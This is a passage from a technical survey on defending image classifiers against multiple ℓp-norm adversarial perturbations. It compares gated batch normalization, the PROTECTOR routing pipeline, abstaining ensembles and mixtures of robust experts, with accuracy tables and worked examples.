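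Union accuracy over the clean videos and all four attacks was 40.7% when the correct branch was selected by hand and 34.8% when the learned router selected it. Accuracy on clean videos fell from 83.7% to 74.2% with the router. The 5.9-point drop in union accuracy is only a rough measure of the effect of automatic selection, because the two versions were also trained differently, with the router and the classifier learning together in the routed version. The routed version still had twice the union accuracy of AVG, the best shared model in the comparison, at 17.3%.

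### Gated batch normalization step by step

Unlike MultiBN, GBN has branches that correspond to norms, with one each for clean, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ images, and a separate gate at every normalization layer. An image can therefore take the ℓ2 branch in one layer and the ℓ∞ branch in the next.

The first gate has two convolutional layers followed by a layer that outputs four weights. The later gates have only two fully connected layers, the first with 512 units. Each gate applies a softmax so that its four weights are positive and add up to 1.

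1. PGD perturbs a batch of 64 clean images in three ways, once within each norm ball, which gives four batches.
2. Each batch passes through the whole network by its own branch. The training procedure knows the type, so it does not need the gates here.
3. Each branch updates its stored mean and variance from its own batch.
4. Every gate receives the layer's input and learns to predict the type. For an image of type k, its loss is −log gₖ, where gₖ is the weight it gave to the correct branch.
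5. The rest of the network learns from the classification losses of all four batches, added together.

At test time the type is unknown, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of all four branches:

output = g₀y₀ + g₁y₁ + g₂y₂ + g₃y₃

Here y₀ to y₃ are the same input normalized with the clean, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ branches. The routing is soft because the gates blend these outputs. The classification loss never passes through the gates, so they learn to identify the perturbation type, even when another branch would classify the image better. The shared layers never train on blended outputs, although they receive them at test time.

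In this invented example, every branch has γ = 1 and β = 0, and an ℓ∞ perturbation has raised one channel's value at one position from 1.2 to 2.0.

| Branch | Stored mean | Stored standard deviation | Normalized value of 2.0 | Gate's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| ℓ1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| ℓ2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.60 |

The correct branch gives 0.8. Without the attack, the value would have been 1.2, and the clean branch would have turned it into (1.2 − 0.4)/1.0, which is also 0.8. In this ideal case, the next layer receives the same number whether or not the image was attacked. The gate is only fairly sure of the type, so the actual output is

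0.05 × 1.6 + 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.93

If the gate misclassified the image as clean and gave the clean branch a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the output would be 1.42. An ordinary layer whose statistics came from an equal mixture of the four types would turn the clean value into 0.48 and the attacked value into 1.09.

Real branches can't align every image so neatly, because they correct only the mean and spread of a whole population. Subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation doesn't change a distribution's shape, so the normalized output of each type has the Gaussian distribution that Liu and colleagues describe only if the input was already Gaussian. As evidence of alignment, they plotted the features of 100 clean images from one class and their attacked versions in two dimensions. Each clean image tended to lie near its attacked versions after a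 GBN layer, but not after an ordinary one.

### Robust accuracy on three datasets

On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues trained every defence on the same ResNet-20. They also tested a two-branch version of Xie and Yuille's design, with a gate they added to choose between one branch for clean images and one for all attacked images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the radii used for their specialists.

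| Defence (CIFAR-10, ResNet-20) | Clean images | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 80.6 | 44.9 | 59.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |
| MAX | 77.0 | 33.3 | 56.0 | 25.1 | 24.9 |
| MSD | 79.1 | 43.7 | 58.9 | 38.0 | 37.9 |
| Two branches with a gate | 79.4 | 44.9 | 20.8 | 40.1 | 20.7 |
| GBN | 80.7 | 57.7 | 68.9 | 49.9 | 48.7 |

GBN beats MSD, the best shared model, by 10.8 points in union accuracy without losing accuracy on clean images. The margins were similar on larger networks, at 50.6% to 38.9% on VGG-16 and 51.5% to 40.0% on WideResNet-28-10.

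These gains are larger than routing alone can explain. Among Liu and colleagues' three specialists, the best accuracy was 34.2% under ℓ1, 51.0% under ℓ2 and 42.1% under ℓ∞. A perfect router would only match these figures, and GBN exceeds them by 8 to 24 points. Sharing the convolutions may account for part of the difference, since AVG also beats the specialists on ℓ1 and ℓ2. On ℓ∞, however, AVG is 13 points below the ℓ∞ specialist, while GBN is 8 points above it. Either the branches let the shared layers benefit from all the perturbation types without the usual conflict, or the attacks missed some adversarial examples. Attacks aimed at the gates can test the second possibility.

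The low ℓ2 score of the two-branch version comes from a single attack. Its accuracy was 60.5% under ℓ2 PGD but 20.8% under Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. A gate trained on full-size PGD perturbations might mistake these small ones for clean images and send them to the undefended branch. That would not by itself explain why GBN, which also has a clean branch, had 74.9% accuracy under the same attack, higher than its accuracy under PGD.

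The margins are even larger on the other two datasets. The MNIST radii are 10 in ℓ1, 2 in ℓ2 and 0.3 in ℓ∞, and the Tiny-ImageNet radii are the same as for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and network | Defence | Clean images | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | MSD | 97.3 | 41.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| MNIST, LeNet | GBN | 98.7 | 73.2 | 93.2 | 69.1 | 68.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | MSD | 28.8 | 7.6 | 11.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
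| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | Two branches with a gate | 45.7 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 19.4 | 20.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | GBN | 43.4 | 44.2 | 42.1 | 38.7 | 38.9 |

On MNIST, one defence, TRADES, beat GBN on the perturbation type it was trained against. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. It reached 77.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, but its union accuracy was only 9.8%.

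The Tiny-ImageNet figures are harder to accept. Union accuracy can't exceed ℓ∞ accuracy on the same images, but the reported union accuracy is higher by 0.2 points for GBN and 0.6 for the two-branch version. GBN is also more accurate on ℓ1-attacked images than on clean ones. Leaving the images unchanged would have caused more errors than the attack did, so the ℓ1 figure can't be a worst case. The comparison with MSD isn't very informative either, because Liu and colleagues found that MSD hardly converged on this dataset, and its accuracy is low even on clean images.

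All these figures come from the 2020 version of the work, whose abstract gives GBN's lead as 10 to 20%. The abstract of the journal version, *Towards Defending Multiple ℓp-Norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2024), describes the lead only as "large margins". It also replaces the multi-domain hypothesis with the observation that different perturbations produce different batch normalization statistics.

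### Ablations and cost

Liu and colleagues varied the position of GBN in a VGG-16. When only one layer used GBN, clean and robust accuracy were both higher the earlier that layer was. Robustness rose further as they added GBN to more layers, while clean accuracy stayed about the same. The best gate design was the mixed one, which uses convolutions only in the first gate. They suspect that the first gate needs convolutions because the statistics of the four types barely differ in the first layer, and that convolutions in every gate would make the gates overfit the training images.

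Replacing the weighted sum (soft routing) with the top-scored branch (hard routing) made almost no difference. Under PGD, the ResNet-20's accuracy with hard and soft routing was 58.2% and 58.5% for ℓ1, 69.6% and 69.5% for ℓ2, and 59.9% and 60.1% for ℓ∞. This is surprising, because the last of the 19 gates misclassifies about one image in three. Hard routing must therefore send many images through a wrong branch in the deeper layers, apparently with little loss of accuracy. But in Lo and Patel's network, accuracy collapsed under some attacks when every layer used a wrong branch. Perhaps GBN's deeper branches are nearly interchangeable, or perhaps correct routing in the early layers makes up for later mistakes.

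Another experiment left one norm out of training, together with its branch. The next table gives accuracy under PGD, in per cent.

| Defence (CIFAR-10, ResNet-20) | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBN, all branches | 58.5 | 69.5 | 60.1 |
| GBN without ℓ2 | 57.4 | 41.8 | 57.2 |
| GBN without ℓ1 | 40.9 | 65.4 | 56.8 |
| AVG, all types | 47.4 | 59.2 | 42.1 |

Without an ℓ2 branch, GBN's accuracy under ℓ2 attack falls by almost 28 points to 41.8%, which is below the 60.4% that the plain ℓ∞ specialist reached under the same attack. Croce and Hein's results had made the ℓ2 branch look the most dispensable, because their shared network, trained on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ alone, lost only about two points under ℓ2 compared with an ℓ2 specialist.

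Croce and Hein's argument suggests a reason. It guarantees robustness in the region between the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls only for a single classifier that resists both. GBN trains a separate branch against each ball, so it may have no branch that resists both. A gate that has never received ℓ2 images may also send them to the clean branch. Either way, with its parameters split by type, the network lost robustness to a type that lies between the others, at least in this test. Without the ℓ1 branch, accuracy under ℓ1 dropped to 40.9%, close to the ℓ2 specialist's 39.8%.

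The branches need little memory, but GBN takes longer to train and to run. Training a ResNet-20 for 40 epochs on the same kind of graphics processor took the following times.

| Method | Training (hours) | Classifying 10,000 images (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| MSD | 7.7 | 0.61 |
| MAX | 12.4 | 0.58 |
| AVG | 20.4 | 0.60 |
| Two branches with a gate | 30.4 | 1.9 |
| GBN | 31.1 | 2.0 |

Liu and colleagues say GBN requires a comparable amount of computation to the other methods. This is true of the two-branch version, but GBN itself takes four times as long to train as MSD and more than three times as long to classify an image. Like GBN, AVG has to generate three perturbations per image, so GBN's extra 10.7 hours of training are roughly the time its gates and branches add.

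### Statistics or scale and shift

Liu and colleagues attribute GBN's success to its stored normalization statistics. They say that a network's weights store information about the content of images, while the normalization statistics store information about the domain. They count only the means and variances as the branches' extra parameters, and do not say whether each branch also has its own scale and shift. Experiments on clean and ℓ∞-attacked images suggest that this choice matters a great deal.

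*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) trains a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with clean images and ℓ∞ attacks of radius 4/255. With shared batch normalization layers, robust accuracy fell to nearly zero by the end of training. With two fully separate batch normalization branches, it stayed above 34%. It was just as high when the branches shared statistics and only the scale and shift were separate.

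Rebuffi and colleagues also tried group normalization and layer normalization, which compute the mean and variance from each image alone. These layers should have solved the problem if it came from mixing statistics between images. But robustness still collapsed or became unstable until each kind of image had its own scale and shift. Xie and Yuille had found that robustness did not collapse with group normalization, reporting 39.0% accuracy under attack. Rebuffi and colleagues attributed the difference to Xie and Yuille's weaker attack, which had to produce a particular wrong class, whereas their own could aim for any error.

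The separate parameters can also be outside the normalization layers. In a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of tokens, Rebuffi and colleagues duplicated only the classification token, a learned vector of 768 numbers that makes up less than 0.001% of the model's 86 million parameters. With one version of the token, the model was 83.6% accurate on clean images but had no robustness, while with the other it was 49.9% accurate under attack.

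In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on clean and ℓ∞-attacked CIFAR-10 images. To isolate the effects of the normalization statistics and of the scale and shift, they gave the two branches separate statistics, separate scale and shift, both, or neither. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

| Separate for each branch | Adversarial branch, 8/255 | Clean branch, 8/255 | Adversarial branch, 16/255 | Clean branch, 16/255 |
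|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics, scale and shift | 46.2 | 0.1 | 23.1 | 0.0 |
| Scale and shift | 44.6 | 0.0 | 23.4 | 0.0 |
| Statistics | 43.0 | 43.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Nothing | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At a radius of 16/255, separate scale and shift parameters give the whole benefit, while separate statistics give less than half of it. At 8/255, close to the radius Liu and colleagues used, separate statistics work nearly as well as separate scale and shift. Zhang and colleagues say their results refute the older explanation, but that seems too strong for the smaller radius.

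The clean-branch columns matter more for routing. With a separate scale and shift, the clean branch has no robustness, so the defence fails when an attacked image is misrouted there. With separate statistics alone, both branches are equally robust at 8/255, so misrouting does no harm, but correct routing has no benefit either. If GBN's branches share their scale and shift, this could explain why its frequent gate errors do so little harm.

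Only AutoAttack revealed the weakness of the fully shared network. Under ten-step PGD at 8/255, it scored 49.8%, almost the same as the 51.3% with two full branches.

Xie and Yuille plotted the means and variances stored in the clean and adversarial branches and took the gap between them as a sign that the two kinds of images belong to different domains. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the branches also use different scale and shift parameters, which affect the inputs to later layers, so the gap reflected the parameters as well as the images. When they passed both kinds of images through the same scale and shift, the gap nearly disappeared.

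The same flaw may affect Liu and colleagues' plot for their four image types, if the branches in that network had their own scale and shift. It would also offer another explanation for the near-identical statistics in the first layer. No branch comes before that layer, so only the images can make its statistics differ.

The remaining gap in statistics is a poor measure of how harmful a perturbation is. Zhang and colleagues found that, in an undefended network, an attack and random noise of the same size, 16/255, moved the statistics about equally far from those of clean images. The noise lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, while the attack lowered it to zero.

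They then swapped the normalization statistics in a trained network. With the adversarial scale and shift, and statistics measured on clean images passing through the same branch, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 46.6%, slightly above the original 46.2%. With the clean scale and shift, accuracy was zero whether the statistics came from clean or attacked images. Copying the clean branch's statistics into the adversarial branch reduced accuracy to 9.2%. The statistics therefore have to fit the scale and shift they are used with, but it hardly matters whether they are measured on clean or attacked images.

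The layer's straight-line form helps explain these results. A branch with its own scale and shift can learn any slope and intercept, even if it shares statistics with the other branches. If only the statistics are separate, the data determine how the branches' slopes and intercepts differ, and training can't adjust that difference directly. In the finished network, separate scale and shift can therefore do everything that separate statistics can, and more.

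Zhang and colleagues conclude that the branches separate two tasks, accuracy on clean images and robustness, which conflict when they share weights. To support this, they duplicated only the final layer of the network. Under AutoAttack at 16/255, the adversarial copy reached 16.5% and the clean copy 1.3%. They also tried a single set of layers with an extra loss, much like the one in TRADES, that keeps the outputs for clean and attacked images similar. This network reached 23.6% under the same attack and 68.9% on clean images, where the adversarial branch of the two-branch network reached 61.8%. Changing the loss thus improved robustness as much as separate branches did, without a router.

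None of these experiments includes ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks. Robustness to one norm may conflict less with robustness to another than with clean accuracy, in which case separate branches for the norms would help less. But GBN's large lead over the two-branch version suggests that separating the norms does help. Finding the cause would require retraining GBN with shared statistics and separate scale and shift, and then with separate statistics and shared scale and shift.

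## A perturbation classifier in front of specialist models

PROTECTOR, a defence by Maini and colleagues, uses a separate network for each perturbation type, whereas gated batch normalization splits only a few layers by type. It uses hard routing, in which a perturbation classifier assigns the image to a type and the network trained against that type then identifies the object in the image.

### The pipeline in training and at test time

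Let r(x) be the type the perturbation classifier chooses for image x, and let fₖ be the specialist for type k. The pipeline's answer is

fₖ(x), where k = r(x)

Each specialist learns to predict object labels for images perturbed within one norm ball, while the perturbation classifier learns to predict the perturbation type, which the defender always knows during training. The specialists can be trained without the perturbation classifier. If ℓ1 and ℓ2 training are as fast as ℓ∞ training in Croce and Hein's timings, three specialists together take about as long to train as one AVG model.

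Clean images have no perturbation type, so a defender could send them to a separate, undefended network, but that network would almost certainly misclassify any attacked image that reached it. PROTECTOR takes its final answer from a network trained against some perturbation type, which need not lower clean accuracy much. A router that picked one of Croce and Hein's three specialists at random would still have a clean accuracy of about 86%.

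At test time, each specialist also receives images that the router sends it by mistake, with kinds of perturbation it was not trained on. The attacker can also design a perturbation that takes both the router and the specialists into account.

### The gain in union accuracy

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR outperformed earlier defences based on adversarial training by over 5% against the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. A lead of this size can depend on how strong the attack is. Maini, Wong and Kolter had reported that MSD outperformed previous approaches on CIFAR-10 by 6.4 points. Croce and Hein's stronger attack later lowered MSD's union accuracy by 5.6 points, although the older approaches might have lost accuracy too.

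By Croce and Hein's figures, their specialists would exceed MSD's union accuracy by 6.7 points under ℓ∞ attacks and by 18.1 points under ℓ1 attacks if routing were perfect. The pipeline therefore falls behind MSD once misrouting lowers its ℓ∞ accuracy by more than 6.7 points.

Even without an attack on the router, its ordinary errors reduce this margin. The ℓ1 specialist is 22.1% accurate under ℓ∞ attacks. If the router sent one in ten ℓ∞-attacked images to that specialist, regardless of how hard they were to classify, accuracy would fall by about 2.6 points. If it sent one in four, accuracy would fall by 6.5 points, which is nearly the whole advantage.

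### The attacker's trade-off

Maini and colleagues prove that an attacker at test time faces a trade-off between fooling the perturbation classifier and fooling the specialist behind it.

Such a trade-off can be calculated exactly for the simple router described earlier for Tramèr and Boneh's data model. The router picks the ℓ∞ specialist when the absolute value of the strong feature x₀ exceeds a threshold τ, here 0.7, and the ℓ1 specialist otherwise. In this example, the input belongs to class +1, its strong feature starts at 1, and an ℓ1 attacker has a budget of 1.5.

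| Budget spent on x₀ | New value of x₀ | Specialist reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.3 | Above 0.7 | ℓ∞ | Right, since x₀ is still positive |
| 0.3 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 0.7 | ℓ1 | Usually right, since the remaining budget of at most 1.2 barely moves a sum of about 111 |
| More than 1.7 | Below −0.7 | ℓ∞ | Wrong, but over budget |

In the first row, the classifier misroutes an ℓ1 perturbation to the ℓ∞ specialist, but this does no harm. To fool that specialist, the attacker has to make x₀ negative, and every negative value within the budget sends the input to the other specialist. The ℓ∞ attacker can't change the routing, because that requires moving x₀ by 0.3 and the radius is only 0.072.

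For a general threshold τ, the ℓ1 radius must be at most 1 + τ and the ℓ∞ radius must be below 1 − τ. A suitable τ exists exactly when the two radii add up to less than 2, the distance between the two clean values of x₀. With the ℓ∞ radius fixed at 0.072, the system has over 92% accuracy against either attack at an ℓ1 radius of 1.92. At an ℓ1 radius of 2, Tramèr and Boneh's impossibility theorem applies, so a 4% larger radius makes the trade-off useless.

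The example works because misrouting an input takes a large perturbation, the changes that cause misrouting make it harder to fool the specialist, and the specialist that receives the misrouted input resists whatever the attacker can still do. Each of these conditions is less certain for deep networks and photographs.

### How hard the router is to steer

The toy router applies a threshold to one feature, so we know how much an attacker must change an input to alter its routing. A perturbation classifier for photographs is a neural network and can have adversarial examples of its own, even if it is highly accurate on ordinary attacks. Adversarial training can help, and *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks* uses it to strengthen an attack detector against adaptive attacks.

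The overlap between the norm balls, however, complicates adversarial training of a router. Suppose the training attack alters an ℓ1 perturbation until the router labels it ℓ∞. If the result lies in both balls, the error is harmless, and penalizing the router for it teaches a distinction that doesn't matter. A training loss based only on type labels doesn't distinguish this error from one that sends a perturbation to a specialist it can fool.

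*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) examines a related two-stage design, in which a classifier first picks a coarse group of classes and then a class within that group. Simple attacks aimed at each stage separately made this design less robust than a single classifier for all the classes. The first stage was more robust when it separated animals from objects in CIFAR-10, which is an easy task. When the classes were split arbitrarily into the first five and last five, attacking the first stage could be more effective than attacking the second.

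The coarse-to-fine design is only partly comparable to PROTECTOR. In the coarse-to-fine design, a first-stage mistake always leads to a wrong classification, because the second stage can no longer choose the right class. PROTECTOR's specialists can all choose any class, so a misrouted image may still be classified correctly. But PROTECTOR probably also depends on the grouping, since a router has little chance of withstanding attacks if the perturbation types are already hard to separate.

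### Steering and fooling with one perturbation

An attacker can use some of the perturbation budget against both the router and the specialist at once, because one change to a pixel can affect both networks.

Suppose both networks respond roughly linearly to small changes, and their gradients look like independent Gaussian noise of equal strength. An attacker who wants to affect both equally follows the sum of the two gradients. This sum is √2 times as strong as either gradient, and by symmetry each network receives half of the total effect. The attacker therefore achieves √2/2, or 71%, of the effect on each network that they could have had by attacking that network alone. The calculation is the same for all three norms.

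The attacker can also weight the gradients unequally. If steering the router requires a fraction s of the greatest possible effect on it, the attacker can still achieve a fraction √(1 − s²) of the greatest possible effect on the specialist.

| Share of the full effect needed to steer the router | Share left for fooling the specialist |
|---|---|
| 20% | 98% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 71% | 71% |
| 90% | 44% |

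Under these assumptions, the trade-off weakens the attack on the specialist only slightly, unless the router is nearly impossible to steer within the budget. If an attack at half strength is enough to steer the router, the attack on the specialist keeps 87% of its full strength.

Real gradients need not be independent. In the toy example they conflict because the router and the ℓ∞ specialist both depend on x₀. Photographs may produce a similar conflict. An ℓ1 perturbation is dangerous to the ℓ∞ specialist when it changes a few values strongly, and the router could recognize those same changes. An evenly spread ℓ1 perturbation changes each value by only about one brightness step, while the ℓ∞ specialist was trained against changes of up to eight steps.

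But the attacker only needs to disguise the perturbation enough to make the router choose the wrong specialist. They can do this by adding faint noise while leaving some strong changes in place. How much disguise is enough depends on the router, and a proof about a toy distribution can't determine it.

### What the wrong specialist can withstand

Even a weakened perturbation may fool a specialist trained against another type. The specialist should at least resist any perturbation small enough to fit inside the ball it was trained on. For CIFAR-10 at the usual radii, this gives the following lower limits.

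| Attack and full radius | Specialist reached | Largest size certain to fit in its ball | Share of full radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 4% |
| ℓ1, 12 | ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 0.3% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1 | 0.217 | 43% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 6% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ1 | 1.0/255 | 12% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2 | 2.3/255 | 29% |

By this argument, the ℓ∞ specialist's robustness is guaranteed to carry over to an ℓ1 attack only if the attacker gives up 99.7% of the budget. The guarantee is pessimistic because it allows for perturbations concentrated in the worst possible place, and networks often do much better. Croce and Hein tested an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 that was 50.9% accurate under ℓ∞ attacks and 59.4% accurate under full-strength ℓ2 attacks, although the guarantee extends to only 6% of the ℓ2 radius. Its accuracy under ℓ1 attacks was only 5.0%. Sending this network an ℓ2 perturbation would therefore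 do little harm, but an ℓ1 perturbation would make it misclassify most inputs unless the disguise had weakened the attack considerably.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, treat this imbalance as a central problem for routed defences and warn that an attacker who manipulates the routing can compromise the whole system through one vulnerable expert. They therefore exclude experts with poor robustness to their worst norm, even if those experts are excellent on their own type. PROTECTOR trains each specialist against its own type, which favours peak performance on that type. A defender could give up some of this performance to make misrouting less harmful, but the specialists would then become more like shared models, and routing would help less.

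### Spatial and recolouring attacks

Maini and colleagues also extended PROTECTOR to a wider range of attacks and found large gains in robustness against several ℓp, spatial and recolouring attacks. Spatial attacks move parts of the image, for example by rotating or warping it. Recolouring attacks change its colours according to a common rule, such as making every red slightly more orange. Both can change many pixel values by large amounts and still leave the picture looking natural, so the usual norm balls describe them poorly.

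A pipeline of separate models is easier to extend to a new perturbation type than a shared model. The defender trains one new specialist and retrains the router to recognize the new type, leaving the old specialists unchanged. With a shared model, the defender has to train against all the types again, and adding the new type may lower accuracy on the old ones.

The number of possible routing mistakes grows quickly with the number of perturbation types, though. Three types allow six kinds of misrouting, because each type can be sent to two wrong specialists. Five types allow twenty, and the attacker needs only one that works. Hard routing also has trouble with blended attacks, because it sends each image to a single specialist. If an image is slightly rotated and also carries ℓ∞ noise, that specialist may never have trained on the combination.

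### Abstaining when the specialists disagree

A defender can also do without a router by running every specialist and refusing to answer when they disagree. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) analyses this idea for two-class problems in which the learner knows the possible perturbation types but not which one the attacker will use.

Under their loss, a classifier makes an error if it gives a wrong answer or abstains on a clean input, or if any allowed perturbation makes it give a wrong answer. Abstaining on a perturbed input is not an error.

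One of their examples has only two clean inputs, the number −3 with label 1 and the number 3 with label 0. A classifier picks a threshold t and assigns label 1 to everything up to t. The attacker can move the first input by up to a and the second by up to b, and the learner is given neither distance. If a = 5 and b = 0.9, the threshold has to be between 2 and 2.1. If a = 1 and b = 4.9, it has to be between −2 and −1.9. The clean data are the same in both cases, so a learner that must label every input can't determine which threshold to use.

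With abstention, the learner trains two specialists. It trains one on the assumption that only the first input moves, which puts the threshold just below 3, and the other on the assumption that only the second moves, which puts the threshold at −3. The specialists agree on both clean inputs and disagree in between, so the combined classifier abstains there and never gives a wrong answer, whichever input the attacker moves.

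Lechner and colleagues prove a general version for k families of perturbation types, each ordered by size, such as balls of increasing radius in one norm. The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls of all radii make up three families. Each specialist is accurate on clean data, so the specialists rarely disagree there. Under attack, the specialist for the true family still gives the right answer on most inputs, and the others can't form a wrong consensus without it. The number of training examples that suffices is of order

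d · 2ᵈ · k² · log(k/δ)/ε

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of classifiers is, ε is the permitted excess error, and δ is the permitted chance of failure.

This bound is far too large to be useful for deep networks, because d appears in an exponent. The theorem also assumes that at least one available classifier is perfectly robust to the true perturbation type, but in Croce and Hein's comparison, the best CIFAR-10 specialist under ℓ∞ attacks fails on more than half the images.

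If the system answers only when all the specialists agree, an attacker who wants a wrong answer has to fool every specialist into the same error, including the one trained against the attack. Against PROTECTOR, the attacker has to fool only the specialist that receives the image. In Tramèr and Boneh's model, the impossibility result does not hold for classifiers that can abstain. At an ℓ1 radius of 2 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.072, a classifier that answers only when the strong feature and the sum of the weak features agree gives a wrong answer at most 5% of the time under either attack. It answers correctly on about 93% of clean inputs and abstains on almost all the rest.

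Requiring the specialists to agree would reduce clean accuracy more on photographs. If Croce and Hein's three specialists all had to agree, the share of clean CIFAR-10 images answered correctly would be between 58.8% and 84.0%, depending on how far their errors overlap. An attacker who only wants to prevent an answer would also need to fool just one specialist. Union accuracy counts such a refusal as a failure, so it would be no higher than the weakest specialist's, which is 6.3% in Croce and Hein's table. Abstention therefore suits systems that can pass doubtful images to a person, and a router is more suitable when the system must always answer.

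## Mixtures of robust experts

PROTECTOR's router learns from perturbation-type labels, but the router in a mixture of experts usually has no such labels. It trains together with all or part of the experts and learns to favour those that lead to the right answer. Mixtures of experts date from 1991, and many large language models now have this design, which lets them hold more parameters than they use for any one input.

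### A weighted sum, a single choice and a plain vote

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, define a mixture of E experts as

F(x) = a₁(x)f₁(x) + a₂(x)f₂(x) + … + a_E(x)f_E(x)

where fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i for image x and aᵢ(x) is its weight. The router computes a score sᵢ(x) for each expert, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

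aᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ(x)) / [exp(s₁(x)) + … + exp(s_E(x))]

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Soft routing runs every expert, while hard routing, also called top-1 routing, runs only the expert with the highest score and so needs about as much compute as a single model. Hard routing is more difficult to train, because a small change in the scores either leaves the chosen expert the same or replaces it, so the choice itself gives the router no gradient. Sparse mixtures usually provide one by multiplying the chosen expert's output by its routing weight.

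A plain ensemble also combines several models, but it gives them the same weights for every image. Suppose an ℓ1 attack alters a picture of a cat, and only the ℓ1 specialist out of three still classifies it as "cat" rather than "truck".

| Specialist | Its probability for "cat" | Weight in the ensemble | Weight from the router |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
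| ℓ∞ | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Combined probability for "cat" | | 0.42 | 0.64 |

The ensemble outputs "truck" whether it averages the probabilities or takes a majority vote, while the mixture outputs "cat" with either soft or top-1 routing. But if an attacker makes the router swap its first and last weights, the mixture's combined probability falls to 0.21, half that of the ensemble.

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, measured this dilution on CIFAR-10 with five ResNet-18 networks, each trained at a different ℓ∞ radius (0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255). Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, the network trained at that radius was 43.1% accurate on its own, while the ensemble of all five was 20.1% accurate, about as accurate as the network trained at 1/255. These networks differ only in training radius, but Zhang and Wang expect the same dilution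 when the members of an ensemble specialize in different norms.

### MoRE

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)*, built a soft mixture from the following experts:

- one trained on clean images
- two ℓ2 specialists, with radii of 0.5 and 1.0
- two ℓ∞ specialists, with radii of 6/255 and 8/255
- optionally, fog and snow specialists, with two strengths of each kind of weather

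Every expert is a ResNet-18. The gate is another ResNet-18, with one output per expert instead of one per class.

Xu and colleagues first train the experts separately, then freeze all but each expert's last layer and train those last layers together with the gate. In this second stage, they use PGD to attack the whole mixture as if it were a single network, alternating between perturbation types. This is meant to avoid gradient masking, which could arise if the gate never trained against attacks that pass through it. Most of the parameters trained in this stage are in the gate, which has about 11 million, while the last layer of a ten-class ResNet-18 has only 5,130. To add a perturbation type, a defender trains a new expert and repeats the second stage.

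The next table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the version without weather experts. The radii are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 1.0 in ℓ2, which is twice the usual ℓ2 radius. The RayS attack searches for the nearest decision boundary using only the model's predicted labels.

| Attack | ℓ2 specialist | ℓ∞ specialist | MAX | AVG | MSD | MoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 80.73 | 81.28 | 69.96 | 71.87 | 76.21 | 81.75 |
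| DeepFool, ℓ2 | 56.40 | 46.00 | 50.80 | 49.50 | 51.20 | 52.50 |
| DeepFool, ℓ∞ | 53.40 | 54.80 | 49.50 | 49.00 | 50.20 | 50.60 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 47.97 | 35.57 | 44.13 | 43.21 | 43.92 | 48.75 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 39.29 | 48.01 | 42.43 | 40.30 | 42.83 | 41.95 |
| RayS, ℓ2 | 54.40 | 53.80 | 51.67 | 54.50 | 44.73 | 59.50 |
| RayS, ℓ∞ | 40.00 | 46.50 | 43.40 | 43.21 | 41.11 | 46.20 |

MoRE beats all three shared models on clean images and under five of the six attacks. The exception is ℓ∞ PGD, where MoRE's 41.95% is below MSD's 42.83% and well below the ℓ∞ specialist's 48.01%. This exception matters because a model's union accuracy cannot exceed its lowest accuracy under any single attack, which is 42.4% for MAX, 42.0% for MoRE, 41.1% for MSD and 40.3% for AVG. The table therefore gives no reason to expect MoRE to have higher union accuracy than MAX. Xu and colleagues highlight gains of up to 5.54 points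 in ℓ2 and 14.77 points under RayS, but these are gains over AVG and MSD respectively, the weakest shared model in each case.

The clean expert also contributes surprisingly little. Alone, it is 95.25% accurate on clean images, but the mixture reaches only 81.75%, about the same as the ℓ∞ specialist. A likely reason is that the clean expert has zero accuracy under PGD, so the gate can't safely give it much weight even for images that look clean.

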